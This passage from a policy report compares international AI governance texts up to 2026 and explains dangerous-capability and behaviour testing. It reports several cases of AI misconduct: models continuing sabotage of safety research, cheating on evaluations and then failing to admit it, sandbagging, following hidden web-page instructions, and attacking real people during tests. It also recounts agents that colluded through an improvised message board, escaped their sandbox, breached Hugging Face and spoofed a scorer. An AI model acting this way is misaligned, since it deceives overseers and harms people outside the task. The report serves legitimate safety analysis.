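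The signatories in Paris did promise to keep addressing one kind of risk, AI's risks to information integrity (people's ability to find reliable information and recognise fakes). In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed this but also found concrete measures lacking. It counted 62 signatories, including China and India, about twice as many as at Bletchley.

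The next summit, in India, kept the optimistic tone of Paris, as observers had expected (*Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, The Star, 2025). In the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Its themes include access to computing power, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. It does not describe a catastrophe, and its measures are voluntary.

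The wording became weaker as the number of signatories grew, from 29 at Bletchley to 88 in New Delhi. Four summits are too few to establish that large groups can't agree on strong wording, because the hosts' aims changed at the same time. Britain wanted a summit about safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted to spread the benefits of AI.

### The texts that bind someone

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the states that ratify it to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider how severe and probable the effects are, and whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. HUDERIA, the assessment method illustrated earlier with the welfare office, is guidance that can help them do this.

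The Convention is aimed more at discrimination and unlawful surveillance than at pandemics. It doesn't mention AI-enabled pandemics, but an assessor could include one because it would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. The Convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. States must apply it to public authorities, but can choose other ways to address the risks from private companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

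EU law is much more specific about developers' duties. The AI Act requires companies, wherever they are based, to evaluate the general-purpose models with systemic risk that they offer in the EU, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The preamble mentions the risks of models copying themselves, attacks on computer systems, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns this into a list. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

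- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, for example of voters

The company must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way to do so. The Code is the only text here that obliges frontier model developers to assess specific, named catastrophic risks.

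The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe and the UN have also each excluded military AI in some form. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use could at least argue that the Act doesn't cover it, even though most catastrophes would spread regardless of where the developer sells its products.

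No worldwide treaty fills these gaps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, recommends one for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Government safety institutes would oversee audits of the developers and have the power to pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

### The calls of autumn 2026

Diplomats began discussing severe harm again after AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017.

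Norway's prime minister and Finland's president opened that week with a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which 22 leaders warn of "serious risks to safety and security". The leaders ask companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

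Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is ambitious because the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities under binding agreements, while the leaders only ask member states to explore creating an institution and don't specify any thresholds. They call testing mandatory but don't say who would compel the companies to do it. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

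Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that governments were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years. He said the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He thought that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. Enforcing existing law is a sensible response to hacking, but courts can punish a company only after the harm is done, and punishment can't undo a harm such as a pandemic.

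#### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris again, and this time the resulting text covered catastrophic risks. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework is to concentrate on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, "including loss of control". These subjects overlap closely with the EU's list, and the text does not limit them to non-state actors or civilian uses.

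The commitments vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The shutdown commitment applies even during training and internal use, which goes beyond the usual focus on released products. The wording on outside testing is far more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a commitment further qualified by "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice. A company that considers its current testing arrangements sufficient could sign this commitment without changing them.

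In another passage, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires nothing in a country without such standards. They also "recognize the value" of sharing information on serious incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. That is true of the Call as a legal text, because it contains no penalty or deadline.

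The Dutch government listed nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American Treasury secretary was at the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to access markets. If the EU required this, the Call would also affect companies that did not want to sign it.

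#### The Bridgetown summit

Macron made that argument in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules.

Secretary-General António Guterres cited warnings by leading developers about potential existential risks, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He then asked member states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with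 shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

Guterres asked for less when he spoke to reporters at the close. He said the summit was calling on member states "to begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Starting discussions within a year is much easier than finishing a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

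He also warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons, a matter that the Panel may not assess. He repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, instead emphasizes AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in that capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

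### The texts side by side

| Text | Strongest words for harm from AI | Duty to assess | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | "Undue risks" to human rights | None; encourages impact assessments | Nobody | Military AI |
| Pact for the Future (2024) | "Catastrophic and existential risks", but not about AI in particular | A pledge to keep assessing military AI | Nobody in law | Any link between those words and AI |
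| The Compact (2024) | "New risks for humanity" | A panel is to write assessments | Nobody in law | Any named catastrophe |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | "Risks" | One report a year | The Panel | Military AI |
| Bletchley (2023) | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Nobody in law | No express exclusion |
| Seoul ministers (2024) | "Severe" risks | A pledge to work on thresholds | Nobody in law | Weapons programmes run by states |
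| Paris summit (2025) | Risks to information integrity | None | Nobody in law | Any named catastrophe |
| New Delhi (2026) | Nothing stronger than concern for security and trust | None | Nobody in law | Any named catastrophe |
| Council of Europe Convention (2024) | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes | States that ratify it | Defence; national security if a state wishes |
| EU AI Act and Code (2024, 2025) | "Systemic risk", including loss of control and weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Developers of the most capable models in the EU | Military, defence and national security uses |
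| Norway and Finland's call (2026) | "Serious risks to safety and security" | None; asks for mandatory testing | Nobody in law | No express exclusion |
| Paris Call (2026) | "Loss of control", "large-scale damages" | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Nobody in law | No express exclusion |
| Bridgetown (2026) | Existential risks, in Guterres's speech | None; he proposes a framework | Nobody | Binding rules |

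A government can cite several of these texts in support of an assessment of catastrophic risk, but it needs the EU's law or one of its own to force a developer to carry one out.

### The case for putting other matters first

Many governments would defend the gaps because a UN agreement has to be acceptable to countries with very different interests. The Pact showed how fragile such agreements are. The President of the General Assembly told members that the texts "embody compromise on the part of all sides", according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. Russia's representative replied that governments had not reached the consensus they had promised, and introduced an amendment, which the Assembly declined to consider. States that argued about general principles until the last morning might never have agreed on a passage about AI and human extinction. Without an agreement, the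 Panel would not exist, and nobody at the UN would be assessing these risks.

The same defence applies to the military exclusion. If negotiators had insisted on covering nuclear command systems, they would have turned a discussion about science into one about arms control, which has its own forums and moves very slowly.

The immediate problem for most member states is too little AI and too few people who understand it. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six, according to figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, presented around the Bridgetown summit. A government with no frontier developer in its country can't test these models or stop their release, but it can train engineers and set up a response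 team, which would help with fraud now and with a much larger attack later.

She may also suspect that rich countries will use talk of catastrophe to justify keeping the best models for themselves. They have kept technologies before while telling poorer countries that these were too dangerous for them. Mottley's demand that every country have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms is partly a response to this concern.

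Present harms have a further claim to priority because governments can name their victims. Someone whose face appears in deepfake pornography needs a remedy this year, and the evidence that she was harmed is complete. Tech Policy Press' *AI safety met the guillotine in Paris* takes this view of the 2025 summit. It argues that policymakers adopted the broad term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. The term let them discuss real problems such as cybersecurity and disinformation while calming the people who feared extinction. On this view, dropping the term was an improvement because governments could discuss each risk on its own evidence.

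### The case that the leading powers stand in the way

Critics see a simpler pattern, in which governments leave out whatever the most powerful states refuse to accept. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the United States declined to sign the summit's statement in 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. In 2026 the United States voted against the Panel's members and did not join the Norwegian and Finnish appeal or the Paris Call. China has signed texts that place no demands on it, including those from Bletchley and New Delhi, but none of the 2026 calls for testing.

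Both powers have a strong reason to behave like this. Each believes the leader in AI will gain an economic and military advantage, and neither can easily check what the other's laboratories are doing. A promise to test or delay a model would then hold back whichever side kept it. The AFP report *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, published by HeadTopics, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two compete. It adds that President Trump preferred a voluntary code of conduct, which American technology executives accepted in September.

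Other governments know this. They want the United States and China to take part, since an agreement without them would miss most frontier models, so they remove from their drafts what either would reject. The military exclusion fits this explanation especially well. The states with the most advanced military AI have the most to hide from a scientific panel, and the United States drafted resolution 78/265, which contained the exclusion before the Panel existed. Developing countries gain nothing from the exclusion. Their people may die in a war or famine caused by the failure of another country's early-warning system, over which they had no influence.

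Critics add that concern for development can't justify leaving catastrophes out, because poor countries would suffer most from a pandemic. They have fewer hospitals and can't be the first to buy vaccines. Naming the risk in a text would also require no training or computing power.

### Which gaps each explanation fits

Twenty-eight governments from every inhabited continent, including rivals and developing countries, accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration. This counts against the view that consensus prevents strong language. Both leading powers signed, which also counts against blaming them for the absence of such language elsewhere. The Declaration contained no obligations, and the two powers seem to have had little trouble accepting alarming descriptions that didn't commit them to act.

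The 2025 Paris statement doesn't fully fit the critics' account either. Britain refused to sign partly because the statement did too little on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). France's interest in investment better explains the missing risks, and India's interest in development explains much of the New Delhi text.

The evidence therefore suggests that the gaps have different causes. Whether a text mentions catastrophe depends largely on the host and its priorities. Resistance from the leading powers better explains why there is no worldwide duty to test models, and probably also explains the military exclusion. The record of the negotiations is too thin to be sure, since governments seldom explain in public why they wanted a sentence removed.

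The framework that Guterres wants by late 2027 would be a good test of whether the main obstacle to agreement is development or the rivalry between the United States and China. If it is development, most countries should be willing to accept a duty to test frontier models in exchange for the training and computing power they asked for in Bridgetown. If it is the rivalry, that bargain will fail even if the money is available, because neither country needs it.

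## Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour

In autumn 2026, governments called for tests of frontier models but said little about what a test result would show. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can take a step towards a severe harm, or help a person take it. Testers use a safe task in place of a harmful one and infer the danger from the result.

### Five steps from a harm to a conclusion

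To find out whether a new model would help novices produce a dangerous virus, a tester has to go through five steps, and can make a mistake at each.

1. *Describe the harm.* She specifies who might cause it, with what resources and through which steps. "Helps with biological weapons" is too vague to test, but "raises a novice's chance of completing this laboratory work" is specific enough. If she considers only novices, she will learn nothing about what a trained biologist could do with the model.
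2. *Choose a task that stands in for the harm.* The task should be harmless but require similar skills. It may turn out easier than the real thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests hacking on practice networks without active defenders or detection tools, as UC Today reports. It may also leave something out, as a written exam leaves out manual skill.
3. *Draw out the model's best performance.* Testers call this elicitation. They give the model tools, time and good instructions, because a determined attacker would do the same. If they stop too early, they underestimate the model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognise tests, and found that questions which brought out this ability in one model could perform near chance with another.
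4. *Compare with a baseline.* The tester is looking for uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available, such as a search engine. If she compares the model with no help at all, she will exaggerate the uplift.
5. *Infer the danger.* She decides what the result implies for other people and for conditions outside the test. A result from students in a well-equipped laboratory may not hold for a terrorist in a garage, and this year's result may not hold for next year's model.

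### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are the easiest tests to run, because every model gets the same tasks and a computer can often do the marking. Top scores on general benchmarks have risen very quickly. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, and the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

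AISI's hacking tasks test something closer to a dangerous ability. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' summary of AISI's results, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

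Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is more informative. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so both results probably understate what current models can do.

In biology, frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). But experts wrote many of the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks are therefore most useful for screening. If a model tested at its full ability fails easy questions about laboratory work, it is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through that work. A high score is a reason to run a more expensive test with people.

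### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest published trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

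The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
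|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actually completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells, but if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it.

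Hong and colleagues rightly warn against reading this trial as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, which are now more than a year old. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop many novices in reality.

The evidence on newer models is weaker. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise where teams that included experts worked on scientific scenarios for up to 16 hours. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above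 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are also people's estimates, which can be far off, as the forecasts in the table show.

Other researchers avoid the cost of a laboratory by testing novices on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one such study, with 10 participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 from science and engineering. This design makes it easier to test each new model, but it does not test whether people can do the manual work.

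### What the null result excludes

A null result is one in which researchers find no statistically significant effect. Hong and colleagues' main result is an example, and a confidence interval shows which effects it still allows. A simple version of the calculation takes three steps:

- The ratio of the two success rates is (4/77) ÷ (5/76), or 0.79.
- The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65.
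- Dividing and multiplying 0.79 by e^(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.58, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 2.83.

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and obtained an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or having any effect in between. The trial is evidence against a tenfold increase, but not against a doubling. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.15 (40.4 ÷ 18.8), which is also within the interval.

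The trial was imprecise because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 425 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

The result is more informative in absolute terms. The data are hard to reconcile with more than about seven additional completions per 100 novices, which rules out the increase of more than 20 percentage points that the researchers had assumed. Whether seven in 100 is small depends on how many people would try and what each success could lead to.

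The researchers also pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. Still, the evidence fits modest help better than no help.

### What tests of behaviour record

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked. A test of behaviour also records what the model does when it has a choice: whether it breaks a rule, whether it reports doing so afterwards, and what reasoning it writes down. A model's skill at hacking does not show how often, if ever, it would attack something without permission.

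One AISI test has the model continue from a point where sabotage of safety research is already under way. AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but a result of zero also needs a confidence interval. As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Zero in 300 runs would be compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 acts of sabotage in a million similar situations.

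AISI also looked for cheating, which it defines as breaking a rule or going outside what a task allows to reach the goal. It gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and some attacked systems unrelated to the task. When testers asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, so AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to how developers train their models. AISI notes that the counts are lower limits because the automated monitor misses some cases.

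Models differ widely in how often they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task, according to tests by the safety company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given 1,000 such opportunities a day, even the best of these models would cheat about eight times. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations that agents encounter, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

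Testers can also check whether a model's behaviour matches its answers to questions about the same act, because a questionnaire about ethics alone would miss any mismatch. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people during a test. In the simulations, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

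### Leaked answers

Many benchmark questions are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. The Panel warns that the model's score may then not carry over to similar questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 68% (20% + 0.6 × 80%).

A model that has trained on a test's scenarios may do well on those and badly on others. This error leads to false alarms in tests for dangerous abilities and false reassurance in tests of good behaviour.

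It is hard to say how often test material leaks into training data. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40, but those problems include wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions as well as leaks. It cites OpenAI's finding that high scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, increasingly reflected exposure to the material in training, which inflates scores, while the marking rejected some solutions that worked, which lowers them.

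### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its users can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and scores are near the highest level observed. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get *R*. The saturation index is e^(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty.

For example, the best model might score 94% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best 90%. Akhtar and colleagues count the 400 questions as 20 (the square root) so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. The uncertainty is then 8.6 points, *R* is 0.47, and the index is 0.80, which they classify as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

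The figure of 29 depends heavily on the square root. If all 400 questions counted in full, the index in the example would fall to about 0.01, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice and report that fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. Their finding that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others is therefore firmer than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

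Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though the sample included only four private benchmarks. Secrecy protects against leaked answers but may not stop developers from optimising for a familiar kind of task, so it may not be enough for a government that wants a test to last.

A benchmark is saturated when every new model gets nearly full marks. This can be a useful finding, since it may mean that models have mastered a dangerous skill. But testers can no longer use the benchmark to show that a model is below a dangerous level, or to measure how far above that level it is.

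### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Li and colleagues report that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

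Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and newer transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among its own models. They also found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the transcripts of real use, because those by Claude models looked more natural to every judge. They partly corrected for this, but such scores remain approximate.

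A model that often suspects it is being tested may still behave normally in tests. If it suspected this equally often in real use, its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Testers therefore need to measure how often a model suspects a test, both in testing and in real use, and whether the suspicion changes what it does. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

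Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better, because it is being watched, or worse, because nothing in a simulation seems to have consequences. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the July incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model behaves as people intend, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. That decision was honest, but it left the developer without an independent opinion.

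If a test can't be trusted, people could monitor the agents in use instead, but that is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of new models before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were found to be weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

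### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also perform worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that models can sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but found no evidence that they had attempted it spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and spontaneous sandbagging would be hard to detect.

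In an auditing game, investigators look for a problem that others have planted. AISI has used one to test ten methods of detecting underperformance. Such games are valuable because the organisers know the right answer and can count how often the investigators miss it.

Underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities can make a model look less dangerous than it is, but not more. A high score therefore remains good evidence of those abilities, provided the model didn't cheat. A low score is convincing only if testers have reason to think the model performed as well as it could.

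### Testing the system people use

Most of these tests examine a model, but in use the model is part of a system that includes its instructions, tools, filters and users. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that methods are underdeveloped for assessing how independently agents can act and how they affect their surroundings. It adds that several agents together can fail in ways that no single agent would, for instance by colluding. One response it lists is to track systems after release, "with real users, real tasks and real environments".

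In the laboratory trial, the models' strong benchmark scores did not lead to many completed tasks, which shows that results also depend on the people using a model. Giving a model tools, by contrast, can make it more dangerous. A model that can only write text can't break into a computer system, but it might if it had a browser and a command line.

Filters such as safety classifiers can make a system safer than the model inside it. Hong and colleagues tested models without them, so their result doesn't show how much help an ordinary customer would get. Testing the filters only in English could also miss unsafe outputs, since the Panel reports that models produce them more readily in languages with little training data.

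A model's surroundings also affect its behaviour. For example, attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. iAfrica reports that, within 15 such attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed the hidden instructions 2.3% of the time and a model from Nvidia 94.3%. Testing the models only with questions in an empty chat window would not reveal this difference.

Realistic tests can themselves be risky. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which agents were given internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened its controls.

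### What a pass is worth

Testers know that a model can break into a practice network once it has done so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed on those attempts, with those tools and instructions. Passing a safety test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it.

Even when a model fails a test, evaluators need to interpret the result. A model that found the answers online may lack the ability it appears to have, and a model that treats the test scenario as fiction might behave differently elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for believing this, and a model that wrongly believes a situation is simulated could harm real people.

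Evaluators accept that passing a test proves little by itself, but they argue that they can find out how good their tests are and improve them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can weaken its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Auditing games measure how often a method misses a problem. Even imperfect tests have found cheating, sabotage and attacks on real systems, and developers can now try to correct this behaviour.

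The case for testing is strong, but it works better for abilities than for behaviour. Testers who may have underestimated an ability can add a safety margin, for instance by requiring safeguards well before a model reaches the dangerous level. It is much harder to choose a margin for a model that might behave well in every test but badly on one important occasion. AISI acknowledges that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when they are confident of success, and that its current method might not catch this.

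When a model passes a test, developers could at least publish, alongside the result, the largest danger that the test would probably have missed. For the laboratory trial, they would report that models may have multiplied novices' success by as much as 2.6. A minister would read that very differently from "no significant difference".

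## What incidents show: the breaches by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from several tests and got into other people's computer systems. Because nobody had staged these breaches, assessors could see what agents do when safeguards really fail. The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, is about the largest breach.

### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

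From May 2026, agents at OpenAI bypassed restrictions during training and tests of their hacking ability. The company had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. That month, some began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report. So many messages passed through the store that it went down on 4 July, according to The Jakarta Post's *When AI stops asking permission* (2026). OpenAI reset this improvised message board and closed the gaps that had allowed it. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy institute cep, reports that a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. By mid-July, agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems, without a person directing the individual steps.

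Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials but found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to The Record. The agents did more at OpenAI, where they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model used only internally and running with reduced safeguards. The company has since deactivated it.

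Much of this account comes from OpenAI. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, but only of the events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. That analysis is valuable because those days include the most important events. But readers mostly depend on OpenAI for what it saw in May and June and how it responded.

Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that METR and Redwood found about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also found that the agents could produce an answer to any of the tasks within hours of finding one another, and that they spent nearly all their later effort trying to make the answers look legitimately earned to the automated scorer. This corrected the first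 explanation, given in Küsters's *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, that the model attacked to steal the answers to its test. Some agents tried to edit logs that the scorer never read. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful spoofing, all of it small-scale.

### The Panel's three conditions

All three of Bengio's conditions for loss of control (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment) were present at OpenAI, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

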